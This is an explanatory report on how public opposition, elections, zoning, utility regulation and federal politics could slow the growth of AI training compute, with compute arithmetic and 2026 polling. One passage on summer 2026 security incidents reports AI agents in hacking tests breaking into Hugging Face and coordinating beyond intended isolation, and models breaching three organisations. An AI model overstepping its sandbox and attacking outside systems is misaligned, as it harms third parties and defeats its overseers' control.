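# Political and regulatory constraints on the growth of AI training compute

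## Training compute and the points where politics can restrict it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point. The largest training runs use more than 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the most capable language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Most forecasts of AI progress extrapolate this growth, subject to the supply of chips, electricity, data and money. Political decisions can also slow it. A county can refuse a site for a data centre, a utility commission can delay a power connection, and a national government can restrict chip sales or the training run itself. The effect on AI developers depends on which ingredient of training compute the measure removes, and on whether it removes compute once or slows its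 growth.

### The ingredients of a training run

Four quantities, multiplied together, give the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it sustains in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes this method beside another, which counts operations from the design of the model and the amount of training data. (The institute is a nonprofit that keeps a public database of more than 3,700 AI models.)

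Meta's Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the identity. Meta trained it on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision, so the cluster would have performed about 10^26 FLOP at full speed. Epoch AI estimates the actual total at 3.8×10^25, which implies a utilisation of 38%. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards its good answers. Epoch AI assumes 5 to 20% for that stage and 15 to 35% for pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a large body of text.

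The identity covers one training run, but a company uses more compute than that in total. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet Epoch AI thinks OpenAI likely used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. A law about the size of a run therefore restricts only the compute in that run, while a limit on hardware restricts the company's total.

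### How fast training compute grows

Training compute for frontier language models (those among the most capable of their time) has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% confidence interval is 4× to 6× a year. Forecasts from 2024 generally use the older estimate of about 4× a year.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2×10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6×10^26 and that its successor, Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26, the largest figure Epoch AI gives for any run. Fivefold growth a year from there would have put the largest run of September 2026 near 3×10^27, but developers seldom publish enough detail to show whether any run reached that size. According to PC Gamer, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 100,000 Nvidia chips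 were behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model that month. If each chip ran at the speed of an H100, 100 days of training at 40% utilisation would yield 3.5×10^26 FLOP; chips three times as fast would yield about 10^27.

These figures are all rough. Epoch AI grades its estimates by confidence, and those with the best grade should be accurate within a factor of three, those with the weakest within a factor of thirty. When compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error equals about eight months of growth.

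Growth has come from three of the four terms. Epoch AI found that, since 2018, the number of chips per run had risen 1.69× a year, the length of runs 1.53× and the speed of each chip 1.41×. More chips therefore account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for roughly a quarter. Utilisation may have improved by 1.1× a year, though only 22 models had usable data. This breakdown is based on an estimate of 4.2× a year for overall growth, which is somewhat older than the latest figure. Among the five largest models at any time, extra chips accounted for nearly half of the growth.

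Lengthening training runs will soon stop adding to compute growth. During a long run, a developer is committed to ageing chips and methods, so a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake it. Epoch AI puts the sensible maximum at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Run length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. Without that increase, compute growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6×, unless developers bought chips faster.

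Chip supply is a tighter constraint. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Combined with training runs that lengthen 1.4× a year, that would increase training compute 3.5× a year. The rest of the fivefold growth has to come from developers using a rising share of the world's chips for their largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers had less than half of global AI compute at the end of 2025, so they have some room to increase that share, but not indefinitely. Some slowdown is therefore likely even without political action, and attributing it to a moratorium or statute would be a mistake.

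Models also improve through algorithmic efficiency, not just hardware. As researchers find better methods, a given capability requires less compute. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the compute required falls threefold each year, with a range from twofold to sixfold. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If methods have become nine times as efficient since the base year, a run of 10^27 FLOP counts as 9×10^27. With training compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows about 15× a year.

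### Technical limits to 2030, and the problem of lead times

In the best-known study of how long the growth can last, Epoch AI forecast in 2024 that a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, given four limits on its size. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, the same increase as from the rudimentary GPT-2 of 2019 to GPT-4. A run of that size would have continued the trend at the time, growth of 4× a year, to the end of the decade.

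| Limit | Supply by 2030 (80% interval) | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, at a single campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
| Power, across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips for training | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Latency | – | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

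An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, and a token is a word or part of a word. Latency limits the size of a training run because some training steps must happen in sequence and signals take time to travel between chips. Past a certain size, a model could not finish training within a reasonable period, however many chips were used.

Power is the first constraint. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. The forecast assumed that chips would be four times as energy-efficient, that simpler 8-bit arithmetic would double efficiency again, and that runs would last three times as long. Under these assumptions, the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts, when all US data centres together were drawing around 20. The second constraint is the supply of chips, because the packaging of finished processors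 and the production of their high-bandwidth memory are slow to expand.

Politics appears only briefly in this analysis, almost entirely in the discussion of electric power. Epoch AI noted that transmission lines take about ten years to complete and often run into political trouble, that regulation could block or delay power plants and gas pipelines, and that climate pledges might rule out some fuels. It thought these obstacles might ease if government wanted AI badly enough. It also doubted that copyright law would much reduce the stock of training data. It did not model limits from public opposition to data centres or from laws on training runs. The figure of 2×10^29 is therefore a forecast of what a willing and well-funded developer could do if its country let it build.

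The forecast also left open whether anyone would pay. Epoch AI later analysed that question and concluded that growth was likely to slow. Because returns are uncertain, investors will fund one expansion, wait for the resulting models to reach customers, and then decide on the next, rather than commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. Each round takes longer than the one before because larger expansions require things that take longer to build. A company can rent chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands of them in about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five.

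Epoch AI guessed that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time between planning a model and deploying it. (The end of the same analysis implies eight months, and Epoch considers four plausible.) OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 2.2× a year at the time. Extending that trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times delays it to around 2035. These estimates concern a company's whole stock of chips, so training runs could still grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of it.

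The spending figures show no such slowdown so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3× a year and Anthropic's 4× as of November 2026. The lead times look about right, since a gigawatt site takes around two years to build.

Epoch AI again treated regulation as a side matter. It mentioned that federal environmental reviews averaged 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, and expected them to delay chip factories less in the political climate of the time. It said political will could shorten lead times through a state-backed crash programme, but did not discuss public resistance. Its reasoning about lead times also applies to resistance, since a permit dispute that delays a data centre by a year postpones investors' next decision by as much as a tenfold increase in scale would.

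### Where a government can intervene

Ideas and data are hard to restrict because people can copy them easily and any number of people can use them at once. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to restrict. Regulators can detect it, since large-scale training requires thousands of chips in a building with a huge electricity supply. Sellers can withhold it from particular buyers. Anyone with access can measure it. A few firms dominate the key steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits. Ownership is also concentrated, with five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding around 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch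 AI's estimate.

The same paper lists weaknesses of restricting compute. Better algorithms and chips erode any fixed limit, some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute, and controls give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. Sastry and colleagues also disagreed among themselves about which measures would be desirable.

Each point of intervention affects one or more terms of the compute identity. A tax or quota on chips reduces the number a developer can buy. Export controls can reduce both number and speed, since a government may ban the fastest chips and allow slower ones. Sites and grid connections determine how many chips a developer can switch on. A data-centre moratorium, which temporarily bans approving or building new data centres, limits the available sites, and disputes before regulators can limit the power supply. When Amazon sought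 960 megawatts from the nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 megawatts it was already buying, arguing that the arrangement avoided the shared costs of the grid.

Finance affects training compute indirectly. A government can restrict lending or withdraw a tax break, but the prospect of regulation alone also makes returns less certain, which reduces the next round of investment. The most direct target is the training run. A compute cap would limit the product of all four terms and a mandatory pause would cut training time, whereas a compute threshold only attaches legal duties to runs above a certain size. Governments could also restrict utilisation. One mechanism that Sastry and colleagues examined is a physical limit on the networking between chips, which would make it hard to connect enough of them for a very large run.

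How much a restriction achieves depends on what developers can substitute. A local ban is easy to work around in theory, because a developer refused in one town can place the chips in another and train across both, though the move takes time. Epoch AI calculated that an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop linking the main US data-centre hubs would add only about a tenth of a second to each model update, and so would still allow runs far beyond 2×10^29 FLOP. A chip shortage is harder to work around, because every alternative site needs the same chips. Developers can then train for longer, up to the roughly nine months beyond which longer runs stop being worthwhile, or take capacity away from customers and experiments.

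### One-off loss and growth loss

Suppose that training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a restriction removes a share *f* of it once. The developer is left with 1 − *f* of what it had, and must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*) to return to its former level. The delay in years is

delay = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln *g*

At *g* = 5, losing 20% of its compute delays a developer by about 1.7 months. Losing half delays it by 5.2 months, and losing 90% by 17 months. Growth then resumes at the old rate, so the delay does not lengthen. A 20% loss would also be undetectable in public estimates of any single model's compute, since even the best have a threefold margin of error.

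A growth loss lowers the annual growth factor *g*, and its effect accumulates. Multiplying compute by a factor *M* takes ln *M* / ln *g* years. If growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, a hundredfold increase takes 5.0 years instead of 2.9, and a thousandfold increase takes 7.5 years instead of 4.3. The lower rate is realistic, since sales of AI computing power are growing at that pace now. Starting from Grok 4, training runs would reach 2×10^29 FLOP in early 2029 at 5× a year and around the start of 2032 at 2.5× a year.

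Many restrictions are temporary, and a temporary slowdown in growth has the same lasting effect as a one-off cut in compute. If compute grew 2.5× a year for two years and then returned to 5× a year, it would remain at a quarter of its former path, a permanent lag of about ten months. That is a far longer lag than a 20% cut would cause, and slower permits and grid connections in many places at once could be enough to produce it.

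All these delays are shorter when measured in effective compute. If effective compute grows 15× a year, losing 20% of training compute causes a delay of one month. Halving the annual growth factor of training compute increases the time needed for a hundredfold gain in effective compute from 1.7 years to 2.3. These figures assume that algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year even with less hardware. Epoch AI had doubts about that assumption, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also require chips.

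## How public concern about AI becomes political action

Public concern passes through several steps before it affects a training run. People first need a grievance, such as a higher electricity bill, a building site next door or an accident. The grievance then has to spread beyond the people it directly affects and matter enough to influence how people vote. Candidates have to take positions, and the winners have to turn those positions into rules that somebody enforces. The process can stop at any step. For example, people dislike many things that never decide their vote, and legislatures often fail to enact what candidates promised.

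In the United States, opposition to data centres went through most of these steps in little more than a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, from August 2026, described the sequence that Republicans and AI executives feared: voters revolt over bills, water and jobs; Democrats compete to offer tougher restrictions; Republicans retreat; companies build fewer data centres; AI companies run short of computing power; and investors start to question the spending.

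### From a grievance to general concern

The Pew Research Center has the longest series of polls on attitudes to AI. It asks American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% of 3,488 adults chose "more concerned" in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when the share went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Over roughly the same period, the largest training runs grew about 25-fold, from GPT-4 to Grok 4, so better models did not by themselves make the average adult more worried. Among adults under 30, however, the share who were more concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026.

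Opinion on data centres has moved much faster. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, has asked voters four times in a year whether they would support or oppose a new data centre near where they live. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. By February 2026, 51% were opposed. Opposition reached 75% in the poll of 8–13 August 2026, which covered 2,045 registered voters and had a margin of error of 2.3 points, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). More than six in ten were strongly opposed. Only 4% expressed strong support, down from 13% a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*.

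Other pollsters found much the same, though the level depends on the wording. Axios reports that when Echelon Insights asked voters in June 2026 which projects they would support in their community, 27% said they would support an AI data centre, the lowest figure for any project on a list that included a nuclear power plant. Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) reports that Gallup found seven in ten Americans opposed to local data centres in early March. A University of Pennsylvania survey in June and July found lower opposition, 61%, but it let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed construction, and a quarter did.

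That survey, which covered 1,320 adult citizens, suggests that anger about data centres is partly separate from worry about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that local opposition had risen 12 points since the spring. Over the same months, there was no significant change in the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country (39%) or the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it (68%), so a worsening view of AI does not explain the 2026 rise in opposition. People who used AI often were much less likely to expect a negative effect than those who never used it (29% against 54%), but almost as likely to oppose a local data centre (60% against 64%). The two attitudes are still somewhat related, since voters in November's exit polls who thought AI did more harm than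 good were also more likely to reject a data centre.

A person may also want data centres built, but not nearby. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on building data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed building them in New Jersey and 65% opposed building them in their own town. Purely local opposition would mostly delay developers, since they could build elsewhere, but national support has fallen too. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* puts support for building data centres across the United States at 65% in March 2025 and about 36% in April 2026, with opposition rising from 14% to 53%.

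Some observers had expected a backlash against AI, but over different issues. In May 2025, Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* predicted the usual cycle for a new technology, in which promoters advertise benefits, problems accumulate and the public demands intervention. Its list of grievances included privacy, bias, false output and security breaches, but not power bills.

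### Bills, water and jobs against catastrophe

In polls, people's objections to data centres are mostly about money and their surroundings. In an OpenAI-funded survey of 1,952 registered voters at the end of October 2026, the polling company TrueDot found that higher electricity bills were the leading worry (23%), ahead of harms from AI and strain on the grid (15% each) and water use (13%). In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry (2026) uses these figures to argue that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were a visible part of the problem that people could vote against. He also points out that 28% of respondents said a feeling that politicians were not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centres themselves.

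The ranking of complaints is less certain than it looks. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July poll of 2,202 registered voters commissioned by an advocacy group, let respondents express concern about as many effects as they liked. The share concerned was 77% each for electricity bills, subsidies of unknown cost and deals without public input, 74% for water and 73% for noise. People who can agree with every complaint tend to do so, which makes these results weak evidence of their priorities.

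The order of concerns changes when people answer in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults that let them do so. Damage to the environment came first, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, distrust of AI and its industry at 13%, and utility costs at only 10%. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, had likewise concluded in April that people cared more about what a data centre would do to their community than about their power bill. Local burdens together far outweigh distrust of AI.

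Job loss is a concern in the debates over both AI and data centres. AI causes it rather than the data centre itself, but like a power bill it is a personal and near-term threat. In Pew's June survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, sees data centres as a symbol of people's fear of losing their livelihoods as well as of energy prices.

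These results show much less evidence that people fear a catastrophe, meaning that advanced AI could escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. TrueDot's category of AI harms could include this fear, but could equally include unemployment or fake videos. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* reports that over 70% of Americans, including majorities in both parties, said AI was advancing too quickly in an Economist/YouGov poll from the spring. A voter could give that answer because of jobs, schools, electricity or extinction. The polls therefore offer good evidence that bills and local burdens can affect votes, but very little that fear of catastrophe does.

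The type of concern affects the type of restriction. Anger over electricity bills leads to rules on data-centre sites, power connections and tax breaks, and companies can reduce that anger with money. In August Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire services in places where it owns or plans data centres. Two days after the midterms OpenAI said it would pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its sites needed. Neither promise would reassure someone who fears the models themselves. That person would want limits on training runs, regardless of where the chips are or who pays for the power.

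### How much the issue weighs in a vote

Opposition to data centres is widespread, but estimates of its electoral importance range from 1% to 57% of voters, mostly because polls ask different questions.

When pollsters ask for a single top issue, few voters choose AI or data centres. In a July survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 29% of registered voters named the economy as the subject they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose AI as their top issue from a list. In an October NBC News poll, 3% chose AI data centres, as Reason noted in *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and TrueDot got the same figure. Exit pollsters instead asked how important each issue had been, so a voter could call several issues major.

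| Question | Poll (2026) | Share for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Top issue from a list | Echelon Insights, June | 1% |
| One issue for candidates to discuss, in the voter's own words | Pew Research Center, July | under 4% |
| Most important issue facing the country | NBC News, October | 3% |
| Most important issue in their vote, out of 15 | TrueDot, October | 3% |
| "Crucial" to their vote | NBC News exit poll | 23% |
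| "Crucial" to their vote | AP Voter Poll | about 25% |
| Crucial or major factor | NBC News exit poll | 56% |
| Influenced their vote "a lot" or "some", asked directly | TrueDot, October | 57% |
| Influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot, October | 33% |

The two TrueDot figures at the bottom come from an experiment that split the sample at random. TrueDot asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only asked how much if they said yes. The share who reported an influence was 24 points lower in the second group. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote when a pollster suggests that it did, which is a reason to treat NBC's 56% as an upper estimate.

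Other issues also scored much higher on NBC's scale. Some 90% of voters called government corruption crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, let 3,000 midterm voters choose up to five issues. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60% picked inflation and the cost of living, while 39% picked jobs and the economy. Healthcare, pensions, corruption and immigration came next, each with about a third, and AI was not among the leading issues.

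An issue can rank low among voters' priorities and still change what politicians do. Six in ten voters strongly oppose a local data centre and one in 25 strongly supports one, so a candidate who defends construction risks losing votes and gains almost none. Few in Washington seem to have foreseen this. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues.

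### The midterm elections of November 2026

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November with their largest majority in half a century. Voters in ten states also decided 47 local measures on data centres and chose restriction in all but one, by Lundry's count. Candidates who had campaigned against data centres won several prominent races.

Texas matters most for the supply of compute because it accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, had once said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause in name only, promised a real moratorium and beat him. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms also won the governorship after calling for a pause on construction. Her win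 ended more than two decades of Republican control of the office. For the first time since 1996, Democrats also took a majority on the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

The clearest test in a congressional race came in Ohio, which Donald Trump had carried in three presidential elections. The Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". An August memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee described data centres as an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, and Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for him, according to exit polls by CBS News (2026).

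Observers disagree about how far data centres caused these results. Amundi's Aidan Yao told Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. The survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo gives some support to a milder version of this claim. Among people opposed to local data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey measured intentions in August, and the causation could have run the other way. Trump enthusiastically supported data centres, so people who had turned against him for other reasons may have turned against data centres too.

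Other evidence points against a large effect. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason, which considers the election a data-centre election, suggests that so many Republicans had changed sides on data centres that the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Democrats may also have run these advertisements in more difficult races. In Wisconsin, a Marquette University poll found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal. The Republican candidate for governor there was attacking his opponent for supporting data centres.

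Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against attributing candidates' defeats directly to data centres. He told Fox 2 Detroit, for *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), that concern about data centres was part of a wider concern about household costs and local taxes. CBS News (2026) likewise interpreted the election as a judgement on Trump and the economy. The exit polls do not separate these explanations, because voters who blame data centres for their electricity bills are also worried about the cost of living.

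An election winner's policies affect the supply of compute more than the reason they won. A governor who won because of grocery prices can still impose a moratorium on data centers. But the reason does affect how firmly the winner will hold to it. If voters mainly want lower electricity bills, a governor can abandon the moratorium once developers agree to pay for their own power.

### From a promise to a rule

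Texas had already shown that a restriction can fail after it is announced. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after Abbott's halt because an automatic system continued to approve them. The state then shut the system down. Hinojosa's promise was also limited. She had asked for a moratorium only until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions, so its length would depend on legislators.

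Governors can act more quickly by executive order. In August Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, ordered new requirements for data-centre developers on energy costs, transparency and the environment, and gave municipalities more say. He had earlier boasted of a $20 billion Amazon investment. His Republican opponent wanted to halt development. When both candidates move towards restriction, some rule becomes likely whoever wins, though it may be mild. After the midterms, several analysts told reporters that they expected tighter oversight rather than broad bans, and that developers might move projects to other states.

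Public concern can also lead to political action through utility commissions, which draw little public attention but decide who pays for new power stations and lines. The new majority on Georgia's commission could make data centres more expensive without banning them. If developers paid the extra cost, the effect on training compute would depend on how much of that money they would otherwise have spent on chips.

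Developers began cancelling projects well before any of these officials took office. They cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 in the face of local resistance, according to Heatmap data. By then, Morgan Stanley analysts were calling public pushback an emerging "binding constraint" on construction. Public grievances can therefore reduce the supply of sites even without a national election.

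### The security incidents of summer 2026

Concern about the behaviour of AI systems reached politics more directly that summer, through officials rather than voters. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

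In September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of that month an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that this inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incidents at most made it more urgent.

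An incident can prompt an official to act within weeks, without an election or a change in public opinion. But an inquiry only obtains documents and testimony. It affects training compute only if it leads to a law, an enforcement order or a company's decision to stop, and officials may lose interest before then if voters aren't pressing them. The pauses that AI companies announced that summer were their own decisions.

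### Money, the White House, China and the economy

The AI industry tried to influence the elections directly. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale. Ruddock writes that its network spent millions on races from South Carolina to Arizona with little success. An affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio, where Husted lost and voters approved all the local restrictions.

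The failure may reflect public opinion on data centres more than the power of money in general. Advertising is unlikely to overcome an opinion that three-quarters of voters share, most of them strongly. Lobbyists are more likely to influence the details of a statute, because few voters follow details such as the size at which a moratorium applies or the exemptions from a tax.

The White House has been the industry's strongest ally. Trump said communities that rejected data centres would become "backwards and poor". His administration has also sought federal pre-emption, which would let federal law override state law. In spring 2025 Congress considered a bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 that July. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice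 Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Federal pre-emption of state AI laws would protect some parts of the AI industry much better than others. It could remove the duties a state imposes on developers of large models, but it would do little about a town that refuses to rezone farmland or a commission that sets electricity rates, since neither relies on an AI law. To override those decisions, Congress would have to take control of land use and local power supply. That would be a far greater intrusion, and it would target the most popular restrictions.

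Supporters of both construction and pre-emption usually argue that if American towns and states hold back the supply of compute, Chinese developers will catch up and the United States will lose the military and economic advantages of leading in AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, accepts that premise and treats public support as a resource the country needs for AI dominance, alongside land, water, electricity and chips.

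The argument that the US needs data centres to compete with China appeals more to officials in Washington than to the public. In the Annenberg survey, negative answers about AI's likely effect on US competition with China exceeded positive ones by 38 points. People who expect AI to weaken their country's position have little reason to accept a data centre on those grounds. A president or a committee chair, however, can act on the argument without asking a town to give up land. It is therefore a better defence against a federal limit on training than against a local limit on construction.

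Economic dependence on AI investment may be a stronger deterrent to restricting data centres. Goldman Sachs estimated that US investment in AI would reach about $600 billion in 2026, or roughly 2% of GDP and 10% of business fixed investment. Six large technology companies had nearly $1.5 trillion in purchase commitments, many of them for AI infrastructure, and a similar amount in lease obligations. A sharp fall in construction would hurt builders, suppliers and anyone with a pension invested in technology shares, and politicians who wanted restrictions would have to justify those losses to voters.

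Dependence can also make a political shock worse. After the midterms, investors who feared a slowdown in construction joined a sell-off of AI shares that Fox 2 Detroit put at several trillion dollars, although the election winners had not yet imposed any new restrictions. Lower share prices can make it harder to borrow for the next data centre. SpaceX, which also develops AI, warned in its share prospectus that social disruption from AI could lead to government restrictions or prohibitions, according to Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors*. The same article notes that past movements against new technology have had very different results: the Luddites failed to stop the machines they hated, while protest helped to slow nuclear power for decades.

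Trump held to his position after the election, and within days he threatened to penalise American companies that built data centres overseas. If he carried out the threat while states restricted construction at home, developers would lose the option of building abroad to get around local bans. The policy would then reduce the total supply of compute, although it was meant to keep AI investment in the United States.

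The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. Its Democratic members have an electoral reason to pursue AI regulation, as the survey researchers point out in Talking Points Memo, but Trump can veto any bill Congress passes until January 2029, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Governors and utility commissioners can restrict data center construction without his approval.

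## Restrictions on building data centres

In the United States, towns and counties decide what companies may build on most land, so a data centre developer usually has to win several local votes. The developer needs suitable zoning, environmental permits, a power supply and often a tax agreement, and opponents can delay or stop the project at each stage.

### How a project wins approval, and how it can lose

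Zoning is usually the first restriction developers face. They want large sites close to power and water, which often means farmland. The Potomac Creek project in Stafford County, Virginia, needed the county's board of supervisors to amend the comprehensive plan (which sets out where the county wants development), rezone the land from agriculture to heavy industry, and permit an electrical substation. The board refused all three requests at the beginning of December 2026, as Eastland reports in *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications* (2026). It had never turned down a data centre before. Its next case, later that month, was a proposal for 37 buildings on more than 1,400 acres.

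In many places a planning commission votes before the elected council does, which gives opponents two hearings. In Osawatomie, Kansas, the commission advanced a large data centre by 5 votes to 3, and the council was to decide two weeks later, according to Weakley's *Osawatomie residents continue to speak out against hyperscale data center*. Some developers withdraw before the final vote. In Prosper, Texas, the company behind "Project Tomahawk" withdrew hours before the council was due to discuss the project, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

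Opponents who lose a zoning vote can sometimes challenge it through a referendum. In April the commissioners of Coweta County, Georgia, voted 3–2 to rezone 829 acres for a nine-building campus called Project Sail. Georgia's constitution allows a referendum if 10% of a county's registered voters sign a petition. That meant 10,971 signatures in Coweta, and officials verified 11,065, according to CBS News' *Coweta County data center referendum petition moves to special election* (2026). On 12 January 2027 voters will decide whether to repeal the rezoning and ban data centres throughout the county. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026) describes the petition as a last-resort model for other Georgia communities. A lawyer for one of the developers has said litigation is likely.

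A council can also change the rules while a project is pending. In 2024, Menomonie, Wisconsin, widened its definition of warehousing to cover data centres. After protests, the council repealed that definition in January 2026 and wrote separate rules, so the developer of a $1.6 billion project has to apply again, according to UA.News' *Menomonie suspends $1.6bn data center project*.

Opponents of data centres can challenge environmental permits in court. *Another One Bites The Dust*, an article in the activist newsletter The Brockovich Report, says a California judge halted a million-square-foot complex because county officials had broken the state's environmental review law. It also reports that a Finnish regulator ordered a Google subsidiary to stop building at two sites until it had completed an environmental assessment. Such rulings often delay a project rather than cancel it, because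 the developer can carry out the missing study and try again.

A data centre's power supply depends on the local utility, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load and what it would have to build. State utility commissions then decide who pays. Local opponents have little say in these studies, but a county can refuse permission for the substation, as Stafford County did.

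Tax terms are settled last or alongside the other stages. In December, commissioners in Callaway County, Missouri, approved a partial tax break for Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company that plans two buildings on 212 acres. The break covers personal property but not real estate (KBIA, *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center*, 2026). In a data centre, personal property is largely equipment such as servers and chips. Crusoe will instead make agreed payments towards public services, which it estimates at almost $100 million over 25 years. Opponents who defeat such a deal raise the cost of this equipment, the most expensive part of the project, without prohibiting the project itself.

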